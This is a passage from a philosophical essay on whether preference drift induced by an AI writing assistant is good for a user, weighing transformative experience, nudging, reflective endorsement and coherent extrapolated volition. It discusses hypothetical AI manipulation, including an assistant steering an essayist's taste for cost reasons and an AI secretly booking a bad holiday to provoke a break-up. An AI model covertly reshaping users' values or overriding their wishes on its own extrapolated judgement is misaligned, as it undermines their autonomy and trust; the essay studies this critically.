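If she objects to the drift, she doesn't have to change back. Like the refugee in Toronto, she may have built a life that she has good reason to keep, however it began. She can keep the taste for short pieces that the assistant helped give her and ask it to start pointing out loose ends worth following. Her not objecting wouldn't prove that the drift was good for her.

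## Transformative experience and choosing for changing selves

Neither the essayist's earlier self nor her later self can settle alone whether the drift was good for her, so we might look for a way to consult both. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through big decisions that people expect to change them, such as having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing these decisions can't say how good each outcome would be for them, although the usual theory of rational choice assumes they can.

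### The vampire and the parent

In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they are immortal, fast and strong, but undead. Suppose a woman who gets this offer asks her friends and relatives for advice. They have all become vampires, and they tell her it is amazing. But they are judging as vampires, and she can't find out whether she would agree without becoming one.

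Paul's cases combine two kinds of change. In an epistemic transformation, someone learns what an experience is like, which she could have learned only by having it. In a personal transformation, her core preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. Either can happen alone. Someone who tastes durian, a pungent Asian fruit, learns something no description could have taught her, but she will probably still care about the same things. A man who moves back to the village he grew up in may come to care about different things without learning anything new about village life.

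In standard decision theory, a person scores each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each score by its probability, and adds the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a teacher scores her present job at 7. A new job has a 70% chance of becoming permanent, which she would score at 10, and a 30% chance of ending after a year, which she would score at 2. The new job's total is 7.6, so under this theory she should take it. She gets these scores by imagining herself in each situation.

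According to Paul, someone deciding whether to have a first child can't score the outcomes as decision theory requires. Only parents know what being a parent is like, so she can't imagine it accurately enough to score it. Even if she could, she might score it one way by her present values and another way by the values she would have as a parent, and decision theory doesn't specify which score to use. Paul argues that surveys of parents don't solve the problem, because averages can't show how this particular woman would find parenthood. In Paul's view, a choice based on averages also wouldn't be authentic, because it wouldn't come from her own understanding of the life she is choosing.

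Paul's solution is for the woman to decide whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, since she can't assign a value to being a parent. She can rationally have a child if she values that discovery enough, or decline if she would rather keep the life she knows.

Paul's appeal to the value of discovery doesn't distinguish good transformations from terrible ones. Someone who becomes addicted to heroin also discovers what that is like and who she becomes. Paul could reply that we already know addiction is bad, but she would then be conceding that we can know something about the value of an experience before having it. Critics have also found a tension between this solution and her demand for authenticity. If an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, someone who chooses to discover something they can't imagine isn't choosing authentically.

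### How much a person can know beforehand

*Expecting the Unexpected* defends decision theory by pointing out that new experiences resemble familiar ones. A woman who looked after her nephew for a summer knows something about parenthood. That may be enough for her to estimate how likely she is to find parenthood wonderful, tolerable or miserable, even if she can't imagine it in detail.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) also treats the unknown score as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that, among parents who were much like this woman before having children, 70% score parenthood at 9 and 30% score it at 2. Her expected score for parenthood is then 6.9, which she can compare with her score for staying childless.

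Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli suggested in 2018 that she may not need a score for the experience. Suppose her partner's wishes make up 50% of her decision, money 30% and the experience 20%. If her partner wants a child and the money is neutral, having one scores at least 0.65 out of 1, even if the experience would be awful, and remaining childless scores at most 0.35. Reuter and Messerli's survey respondents often gave the experience little enough weight for this to work. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give it little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

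There is also some evidence that big changes aren't especially hard to predict. Messerli and another colleague found that people's predictions of their own happiness were no worse for transformative experiences than for ordinary ones. This inference assumes that predicting happiness is close enough to imagining a life, which Paul might deny.

These replies make it plausible that someone can estimate how a new life would feel. They help less with the change in her values, because the parents who score parenthood at 9 are using parents' values. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs says she should use her present values and ignore any she might acquire. But Pettigrew describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a thrill-ride theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik loves theme parks but will probably hate them by then, and it would be odd to pay just because he would enjoy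 the trip today. A defender of present values could reply that Erik also wants his ninety-year-old self to enjoy himself. That reply works only if he does want this, and not everyone wants their older self to be satisfied. The young Russian nobleman, for example, wanted to stop his older self from getting what he would then want.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The essayist didn't face a choice like this, because nobody ever offered her the new life as a whole. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, discusses transformations with and without such a choice. She thinks decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but not very small or very big ones, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not at the scale of atoms or outer space.

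She uses "opting" to mean making a big, self-transforming decision, and contrasts it with "converting" and "drifting". A man who spends a year deciding whether to emigrate, and then goes, has opted. A communist who suddenly loses his faith in the party has converted. Someone drifts if a series of ordinary choices leads him to a life that would have been a big decision to choose all at once.

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy and seemed to approve of what he had become. When she considers whether he chose correctly, she asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" These questions also apply to drift, though the advice to choose for the sake of discovery does not, because someone who drifts never decides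 whether to discover her new self.

Drift also needn't involve an epistemic transformation. The essayist could easily have imagined finishing a short piece in an afternoon, and had probably done so at school, but she didn't foresee that she would stop caring about the alternative. Her case is difficult almost entirely because her values changed.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about gradual change. Callard's aspirant works towards a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. Suppose a student finds string quartets dull but takes a class on classical music because she suspects she is missing something. She would feel that she had failed if she got top marks and still found quartets dull, so she isn't just after the grade. She has a provisional reason to listen, and expects to understand it better once she has learned to hear what is good in the music.

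Elster's character planner reshapes his wants to fit a meta-preference he already has. Callard's aspirant has only a vague idea of what she is aiming at, and her idea improves as she changes. Callard's account therefore describes learning better, because learners often can't say in advance what they will come to value.

To tell whether the essayist was aspiring, we can imagine that she still preferred long essays after eighteen months. She wouldn't have felt that she had failed, so her change was drift. Another writer might use the same assistant because she admires concise prose and can't see why her own drafts feel slack. She might accept the same cuts and end up with the same tastes, but she would be disappointed if she still couldn't tell a good cut from a bad one after eighteen months.

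Aspiration gives the second writer a better claim to have changed herself. It doesn't guarantee that she changed for the better, because a recruit to a fraudulent sect can also strive sincerely towards a holiness he doesn't yet understand.

### Policies that change the judge

People who neither opt nor aspire may still change because someone else arranged their choices. A nudge steers people by how it presents their options, without forbidding any of them, such as by putting the fruit before the cakes in a canteen. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains that many nudges aim to improve people's lives by their own standards. This criterion is fairly easy to apply when people already know what they want, or want help with self-control. The criterion is ambiguous when a nudge produces the preferences that people later use to judge it.

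Paul and Sunstein connected this problem to transformative experience in 2019. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the essayist's earlier self scores her old life at 8 and the new one at 3. After eighteen months with an assistant that suggests cuts, her later self scores the old life at 4 and the new one at 7. If the developer had set the assistant to suggest following loose ends, she would have kept her old life and her old scores. Under either setting, she judges herself better off than she would have been under the other, so the developer can truthfully defend whichever one it chose.

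Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a similar objection from the economist Robert Sugden. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with whichever decision a nudge leads him to make. Sugden points out that any nudge that changes Thomas's decision would then count as making him better off. He also doubts that such a nudge changes preferences at all, since a doctor who dwells on the operation's benefits may only be directing Thomas's attention to them. That could be true of many nudges, but we have assumed that the essayist's fundamental preferences did change.

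Paul and Sunstein allow that we might settle such cases by asking which choice would be better for people's welfare, though they see serious questions about whether we can compare such different lives. Another option is to keep relying on the person's own judgments but count those of both selves.

### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew developed a proposal of this kind after struggling for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. He recommends that a person choose as if she were acting for a group of her past, present and possible future selves. Each self scores the outcomes, and she takes a weighted average of their scores.

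Let *w* be the weight on the essayist's earlier self, which leaves 1 − *w* for her later self. Her two lives then score as follows:

- The old life scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is 4 + 4*w*.
- The new life scores 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), which is 7 − 4*w*.

The new life scores higher when *w* is below 0.375. If both selves have equal weight, the old life scores higher, 6 to 5, because the earlier self prefers the old life by 5 points and the later self prefers the new life by only 3.

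But the two selves may not be using the same scale. In decision theory, the numbers represent how strong each of a person's preferences is relative to her others, and the size of a point is arbitrary, like the size of a degree of temperature. We can therefore double all the later self's scores, to 8 for the old life and 14 for the new one, without changing her preferences. The new life then wins when *w* is below 6/11, or about 0.545. This changes the verdict at equal weights, where the new life now wins by 8.5 to 8.

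For this reason, Isaacs objects that standard utilities don't contain enough information to average across different people, and the same difficulty arises for different selves. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put selves on a common scale. Under the Zero-One Rule, each self gives her best option 1 and her worst 0. The rule assumes that every self cares equally strongly overall, and its result depends on which options we include. With only the two lives on the list, the new life wins when *w* is below 0.5. Suppose we add a third option, giving up writing altogether, which the earlier self scores at −2 and the later self at 3 on their original scales. After rescaling, the new life wins when *w* is below 0.6, even though both selves rank the added option last.

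It seems more promising to find something the person cares about equally before and after the change. Suppose the essayist has always hated toothache to the same degree. If a week of it lowers her earlier self's score by 2 points and her later self's by 1, then each of the later self's points represents twice as much, and we should double the later self's scores. We can't prove that her dislike of toothache stayed the same, but that is a more reasonable assumption than that both selves used points of the same size.

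### Where the weights could come from

Even with a common scale, we need a value for *w*. Pettigrew thinks rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, so he looks for more general reasons to give some selves more weight than others. A present self, for example, may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices benefit her. The essayist's earlier self spent her evenings for years learning to write, and the later self uses that skill every day. This might give the earlier self some weight, although a pianist whose parents paid for her lessons doesn't have to play the music they liked.

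Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves closely connected to the present one through shared memories and beliefs or similar values. Otherwise, a student who despises money might have to study business just because he expects to care about money later, and he would feel alienated from his own choice.

This makes the answer depend on when the essayist asks. Suppose the self who is deciding gets a weight of 0.7 and the other self 0.3. On the original scale, the old life scores 6.8 and the new life 4.2 if she decides at the beginning, but the old life scores 5.2 and the new life 5.8 if she decides eighteen months later. That may be acceptable when she is deciding what to do next, since people can only choose from their present standpoint. But someone who wants to know whether the drift harmed her would get one answer before it and the opposite answer afterwards.

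Giving equal weight to each month of her life would avoid this, but if the drift happened when she was thirty and she lives to ninety, the later self would outweigh the earlier one mainly because the change came early and lasted. An influence would then look better the younger people were when it reached them.

The weights also leave out how one self turned into the other. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that outside forces can change a person's values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy. We could reduce the later self's weight if a manipulative chatbot had produced her values, but we would first need to know which influences were manipulative, and we can't learn that from the averaging.

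Krister Bykvist proposed an alternative in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). Suppose someone will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she were married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that her opinion of the life she didn't choose is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do. If she would score married life at 5 while married and single life at 6 while single, she should stay single, even though she will then wish she were married.

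For the essayist, this means comparing the earlier self's score for the old life, which is 8, with the later self's score for the new life, which is 7. The old life scores higher. Bykvist's approach doesn't need a value for *w*, and it gives the same answer before and after the drift. But it still needs the two selves' scores to be on a common scale, because doubling the later self's scores would put the new life ahead by 14 to 8.

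Bykvist's approach also favours any influence that makes people easier to please. It would favour an assistant that steers the essayist towards wants it can satisfy more fully, however much her earlier self would object. Pettigrew's weighted average would count that objection, which is a reason to prefer his approach despite the trouble with weights.

### Small steps that each self approves

As her preferences drift, the essayist passes through many selves between the two we have considered so far. She might approve every step, as we saw with her monthly cuts, even though her first self would reject the total change.

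A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose she gains one point for every hundred words she cuts, because she finishes sooner, but dislikes departing from her usual length. The penalty for departing from it is the square of the number of hundreds of words, divided by five. If she cuts 200 words, she gains 2 points and loses 0.8, so she approves. Once she is used to the new length, the penalty disappears, and she approves another cut of 200. After twenty cuts, she has gone from 5,000 words to 1,000. She would have refused this change if someone had proposed it at the start, because she would have gained 40 points and lost 320. She also wouldn't go back by small steps, because adding 200 words would lose her 2 points for the extra time and 0.8 for the change in length.

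In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied whether approved steps like these could count as progress. He treats a person's preferences as depending on what she has been consuming. In an improving sequence, she prefers each bundle of goods to the one before it, judging by the preferences that the earlier bundle gave her. He suggests that if such a sequence could take her from bundle A to bundle B, but none could take her back, then B is in a sense superior, even if she would refuse to jump straight from A to B.

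His result concerns preferences that he calls adaptive, in a different sense from Elster's. He also calls the pattern preference conservatism, which is clearer here. It requires that if a person used to one bundle would prefer a second, she still prefers the second once she is used to it. For example, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there.

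Preference conservatism doesn't by itself prevent people from going in circles. To adapt von Weizsäcker's counterexample, suppose a woman who is used to mountain holidays prefers the coast. Once she is used to the coast, she prefers cities, and once she is used to cities, she prefers the mountains. She never regrets her latest move, yet she ends up where she began, so her approval of each move isn't evidence of progress.

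He rules out such circles by adding three assumptions:

1. Preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in the bundles or in her tastes doesn't reverse a definite preference.
2. She always prefers a bundle with more of every good.
3. Preferences are regular. For two goods, take the curve through a bundle that joins all the bundles she likes equally well. If her tastes change, the new curve through that bundle either matches the old one or meets it only there. For more than two goods, he also assumes that if she can improve from *x* to *y* and then to *z*, some mixture of *x* and *z* could replace *y* as the middle step.

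Under these assumptions, he proves that conservative preferences never produce a circular improving sequence. He also proves a converse. Suppose her preferences are continuous, she always wants more, no improving sequence is circular, and what she eventually buys at given prices doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then her preferences are conservative, and there is a fixed ranking *V* of bundles such that she can get from *x* to *y* by approved steps exactly when *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*).

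Both proofs use a simplified model in which tastes lag one period behind consumption. The converse also holds when tastes change gradually, but the first result then requires a further assumption. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) summarizes the theory by saying that improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

The theorems would let economists rank outcomes without assuming that tastes are fixed, but they don't prove that an outcome at the end of an improving sequence is better for the person. For that, von Weizsäcker relies on the Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even if they know their preferences will change, provided they don't expect to end up back where they started. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is plausible for someone whose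 income rises every year. But the essayist's earlier self would prefer to stay where she was if she could see where the cuts were leading, so the axiom excludes the disagreement between her selves by assumption.

The other assumptions also fit shopping better than values. People usually want more of most goods, but the woman who stopped giving to famine relief and her earlier self disagree about whether giving more is better. In the model, only a person's own past consumption changes her tastes, so it doesn't cover changes caused by talking to a persuasive chatbot. Von Weizsäcker also accepts that if where someone ends up depends on where she started, she may well get stuck with something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

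He is also optimistic about businesses that introduce products most people would reject beforehand but approve of once their preferences have changed. Some of these products probably improve people's lives. But here people don't even approve of the step before they take it, so the defence depends entirely on their later approval, which a harmful influence can also produce.

The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes trying out a hard-to-undo decision through small, reversible steps. This is often good advice, and it works well if the person's values stay the same while she tests the decision. In the model, the essayist can restore 200 words but never wants to, so being able to reverse each step doesn't protect her.

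She would notice more if she compared each new piece with her original length instead of last month's. By her original standards, cutting 400 words in total is still a small net gain, but cutting 600 gains 6 points and loses 7.2. Her first self would object at the third cut, long before she reached 1,000 words. That objection wouldn't prove that shorter pieces were worse, but it would give her a moment of choice, which she didn't have while her standards drifted.

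## Judging drift by what the person would endorse on reflection

To decide whether to keep cutting, the essayist could try to work out what her idealized self would say. Bruckner relied on a similar appraisal to defend adaptive preferences but didn't specify how careful it had to be. Philosophers have proposed three tests for a good appraisal. People often treat them as one idea, but a preference can pass one test and fail another.

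### Full information, higher-order approval and history

According to full-information theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, including what the lives open to her would be like. This looks obvious in some cases. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mentions a thirsty man who would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person's desires are rational if they survive her repeatedly bringing the available information vividly to mind.

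But an informed self doesn't have all of our needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, although her fully informed self wouldn't want to because she already knows them. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want her actual self to want. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls this informed self an Ideal Advisor.

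Hierarchical theories test the preferences a person acts on against her preferences about those preferences. Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea in 1971, and Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) built a theory of autonomy on it. As Colburn quotes him, Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. A smoker's preference for cigarettes fails this test if she wishes they bored her, but passes if she is glad to be a smoker, even if she has never heard of lung cancer.

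In historical theories, the test of a preference is how the person would react to learning where it came from. In John Christman's 1991 version, a person is autonomous with respect to a preference if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. This version also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect and that she isn't deceiving herself. Christman later put the test in terms of alienation. The preference fails if, after reflecting on its history, she would feel that it wasn't really hers and would want to disown it.

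Asking what a person would endorse on reflection differs from Colburn's test for covert influence. Suppose a man learns that he took up smoking to impress his older brother. That motive still explains his habit once he knows about it, so the influence wasn't covert. But he may find the explanation humiliating and stop thinking of the habit as his own.

The three tests can give different results for the essayist. She is glad to prefer short pieces, so that preference passes the hierarchical test. Suppose she then learned that the developer had set the assistant to suggest cuts because short drafts cost less to process. If she were disgusted and felt that her taste belonged to the company, the preference would fail Christman's test. It might still pass Railton's, because an informed self could see that short pieces suit her and advise her to keep writing them.

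Her preference for the assistant's company might pass the hierarchical and historical tests but fail Railton's. She is glad to have it, and she might not mind learning that it developed because her friends were slow to reply. But an informed self who knew what her life would be like at sixty without those friends might advise her to call them. She may also have come to crave the assistant's praise a little and wish she didn't. That craving fails the hierarchical test even if it does her no harm and its history doesn't bother her.

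These theories disagree partly because they have different purposes. Brandt and Railton want to know what is good for her, whereas Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and Christman want to know whether a preference is her own, and a preference can be fully her own even if it is bad for her.

### Whether one mind can compare the lives

To advise the essayist, a fully informed self would have to know what it is like to spend eighteen months writing long essays and what it is like to spend eighteen months with the assistant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that relying on such an advisor is unworkable, because some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, an advisor used to finishing a piece in an afternoon may find the slow evenings more tedious than the essayist did at the time.

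We could try to avoid this by having the advisor live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She would then judge the lives from whatever point of view she had once she remembered them all. The evenings with friends might matter little to someone who remembered hundreds of other lives, however much they had mattered while she was living that one. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane, or make ordinary human life look so limited that she would think the essayist better off dead.

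Rosati's objection concerns the advisor's character. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

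Rosati also doubts that the person would have any reason to listen. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the essayist already admires writers who keep learning, an advisor who tells her to take more risks appeals to something she cares about.

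*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies to the problem of comparing lives. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing them in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as we do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks an advisor can assess a life by knowing facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Mark Murphy suggests that a theory might escape the objection by requiring less information, and Norlin proposes requiring only what the person is capable of knowing.

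Requiring less information seems enough for the essayist. She has lived both of the lives she needs to compare, and most of the facts she is missing are ordinary, such as how many of the assistant's suggestions were cuts, whether her friends would still read a draft, and which of her essays strangers would prefer. Learning these things won't drive her mad. But if she can't consider everything, someone has to choose which facts she considers and in what order, and that choice could affect her conclusion.

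Idealizing the essayist could also remove the reasons for what she values. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations this approach removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The essayist likes finishing in an afternoon partly because she gets tired and her time is limited. A tireless advisor could know this but might not see why it matters so much.

David Enoch asks why we should idealize a person's desires if those desires determine what is good for her. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. One answer is that a thirsty man about to drink poison wants water, so telling him about the poison helps him get what he already wants. That answer justifies giving someone simple facts, but not making her more patient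 or more sensitive than she is.

Another answer is to treat reflection as evidence about what is good for a person, rather than as what makes it good. Sobel's objections are less damaging to this view, because a flawed judge can still provide useful evidence. But the view needs some other account of what is good for the person, and philosophers turned to idealized selves partly to avoid giving one.

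### When the higher-order preference is the problem

Marilyn Friedman's best-known objection to hierarchical theories concerns a woman brought up to be obedient to her husband. The woman strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. According to hierarchical theories, she should suppress the first desire. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on it and questioned her ideal of obedience instead.

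The essayist could be in a milder version of this position. Suppose that on a walk she sometimes wants to follow an idea for another 3,000 words, then tells herself that serious writers finish things. If she came to believe this after eighteen months of suggested cuts, her wish may be a better sign of what she cares about than the rule she uses to dismiss it. But we can't always favor the lower-order preference, because then we would also have to favor a smoker's craving over the smoker's wish to quit.

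Hierarchical theories also face a regress. If the essayist's taste for short pieces is her own because she approves of it, we can ask what makes the approval her own. If she needs a third-order preference for the approval, she will need a fourth-order preference for the third, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, after which questions about higher levels no longer matter. Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires are still only desires, so adding more of them doesn't explain why any should have special authority.

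Gerald Dworkin's theory adds a requirement that could help with both problems. A person's reflection must have what he calls procedural independence, meaning that influences such as hypnosis and manipulation haven't subverted her critical faculties. If the obedient wife's upbringing damaged her ability to question obedience, her approval of it doesn't count. The regress can also end, because an approval formed with procedural independence needs no higher level of approval. However, Colburn notes that Dworkin admits he has no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, so the hierarchical theory depends on a judgment about how a person's approval was formed that it doesn't explain how to make.

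Christman's theory makes a person's history central, but the person reacting to that history is the one it produced. After eighteen months, the essayist may think it normal for a writing tool to shape a writer's taste, and may not mind when she learns how hers changed. Her earlier self might have been horrified. Christman requires that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect, but she could reason as well as before and still have stopped objecting to the tool's influence.

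The result of the test also depends on the person's temperament. A proud man may disown his love of jazz when he realizes that he acquired it to impress a saxophonist, while an easygoing man who realizes the same thing may be amused and keep listening. Yet the proud man's love of jazz seems no less his own than the easygoing man's.

### Where reflection begins

Whichever test we use, the essayist has to reflect from some set of values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives discovery a weight of 70% before the drift and 40% after it, and gives the rest to finishing. Each time she reflects, she thinks of three past essays. The chance that any one of them seems to her to favour discovery equals her current weight on discovery. Her new weight is the chance that at least two of the three do, which is 3*x*² − 2*x*³ if her old weight is *x*.

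Starting from 70%, the weight rises to about 78%, then 88%, then 96%, and approaches 100%. Starting from 40%, it falls to about 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and approaches zero. She would sincerely endorse either conclusion, and further reflection would make her more confident in it. In the second case, reflection has increased the drift.

The result changes if she also considers evidence that doesn't depend on her values. Suppose half of each new weight comes from readers who don't know which essays are old, and their opinions favour discovery by 80% to 20%. Both starting points then lead to a weight of about 88%. In this model, the starting point no longer affects the result once the outside evidence has more than a third of the weight, because the gap between two starting points then shrinks in every round. But this works only if she accepts that readers' opinions bear on how she should write,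 and she may not accept that after a fundamental change in what she wants.

Adding meta-preferences doesn't remove the problem. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that the conflict then recurs at a higher level, because a person's preferences and meta-preferences can settle into many different combinations, possibly infinitely many. Choosing where reflection should start is also difficult. If it starts from today's values, it may produce better arguments for the drift. If it starts from her old values, we have to decide which earlier self to use, and that self's prejudices have an advantage from the start.

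It seems better to reflect from both starting points and see where the conclusions agree. The essayist's earlier and later selves might both want her friends back, the earlier one because she loves the arguments and the later one because she wants to know when she has cut too much. They might still disagree about length. She would then have a good reason to call her friends, but she wouldn't yet know whether short pieces are better.

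*On the limits of idealized values* questions whether an idealized self can provide an authoritative standard for what a person should value, and lists circularity, indeterminacy and passivity among the problems. The disagreement about length between the essayist's imagined selves is an example of indeterminacy. Circularity arises if she has to use her present values to decide what counts as good reflection, since those are the values she wants to check. She would be too passive if she waited for her imagined selves to agree on how she should write. If they never agree, she has to decide, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

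### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses an idealized self to say what a very powerful AI should aim for. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that his volition is to have box B. The AI would predict, or extrapolate, humanity's volition and act on it under these conditions:

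- We knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- We thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. With another week to think, someone might find a simpler way to reach a banana.
- We were more the people we wished we were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition excludes the killing.
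- We had grown up farther together. The AI shouldn't predict what someone would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell.
- The predictions converge and people's wishes cohere. Where they don't, the AI should leave options open.
- The AI extrapolates and interprets our wishes as we would want it to. Fred has a say in which of his desires count, and the process can revise itself.

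The condition that we know more corresponds to full-information theories, and the condition that we be more the people we wished we were corresponds to hierarchical ones. No condition directly concerns how a wish arose. The essayist's volition includes only the desires she would want it to include, so it could leave out tastes that the assistant helped form. But the AI would start from her current mind, so the drift could affect the result if it had also changed which desires she wanted to include.

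Yudkowsky uses three measures to limit how much the AI relies on its predictions. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance depends partly on how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would give distant selves more power to prevent things than to bring them about. He would also have a young AI stop or ask a programmer, rather than guess, if the extrapolation became too chaotic.

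Yudkowsky also warns that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to powerful AI systems, but a writing assistant seems close enough to a friend for this rule to apply. It can tell the essayist that she used to love digressions, but it shouldn't quietly make her short pieces worse because it predicts she will thank it in ten years.

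*The self-unalignment problem* gives a more extreme example. A user asks an AI to choose a holiday for her and her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that on reflection she would want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a break-up. Yudkowsky's rule for friends would forbid this, since she wouldn't readily agree. *The self-unalignment problem* describes coherent extrapolated volition as a good aim, but far from a definition that engineers could use to train a system.

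*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies Sobel's objections to the proposal. One is that a person's informed self will give different advice depending on when in her life we idealize her. A possible solution, inspired by Nick Bostrom, is to simulate versions of her with different starting times and later histories, and have them vote and bargain as a parliament. No single version of her has to live through every life and forget each one. The parliament's decision also doesn't have to define what is good for her, because the AI uses it only to estimate what she values.

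The parliament still needs a rule for choosing members. If it had one version of the essayist for each month since she began using the assistant, most members would have tastes that the assistant helped form. Setting the weights in Pettigrew's average raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* also asks why voting should settle conflicts within a person if we don't accept it as a full solution to conflicts between people.

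In another comment there, Yudkowsky questions whether the person who has lived a life judges it correctly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He would use his current values to judge future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to try heroin, but it is less helpful for someone whose values have already drifted, because an addict's current values might favour the drug.

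### Reflecting with the help of AI

If a friend asked the essayist whether the change had been good for her, she might ask her assistant. Its answer would probably be thoughtful, but it would also determine which considerations she saw. She might not notice this influence, just as people in the experiment by Teng and colleagues may not have noticed the chatbot's.

AI can also help people work out what they think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system based on GPT-3.5 that holds a reflective dialogue with each user. In one study, 21 people decided whether an agent picking apples in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully. The system showed each person examples and asked for comments. It then suggested features the person seemed to be relying on and others they might consider. The person explained why those features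 did or didn't matter. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone.

The system then used each dialogue to predict how that person would label new cases. It was 9–12% more accurate than a similar system that collected comments without the reflective dialogue. This is evidence that the dialogues contained information about what people valued, although only 30 people took part, all from one university.

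We can't tell from the result whether the dialogue revealed people's existing views or helped create them. Participants labelled the test cases after talking to the system. Suppose it asked a woman whether it mattered that the agent entered another agent's orchard, and she had never thought about this. If she then started labelling trespassing as disrespectful, the system would predict her labels more accurately partly because it had influenced them. She might be grateful for the question, and her new view might be better. But we would need her labels from before the dialogue to know that her view had changed, and we would need to vary the questions to know whether a different one would have led her to a different view.

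There may also be no settled preference for the dialogue to reveal. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, don't reflect genuine preferences. Some people answer without having an opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, but the researchers found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction.

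The paper gives four signs that a preference is genuine: the person's answer stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, predicts what she does, and fits her related attitudes. We can measure all four, but we need to adapt the test of stability over time when studying drift. If her answer changes over eighteen months, she might have changed, or she might never have had a settled view.

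Asking people again after a week would help to distinguish views that have changed from views that were never stable. Suppose 90% of people give the same answer after a week, but only 60% do after eighteen months. Their views were fairly stable at first, so many of those who answer differently at eighteen months have probably changed their minds. If only 60% give the same answer even after a week, many of the others may never have had a stable view.

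A genuine preference can still result from harmful drift. The essayist's taste for short pieces would probably show all four signs by now, since she has had it for months, acts on it every day and admires other writers who share it. The tests can also miss a change in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters can use "helpful" consistently while one means informative and another means emotionally supportive. A writer who has changed what she means by "a good essay" could likewise pass the tests.

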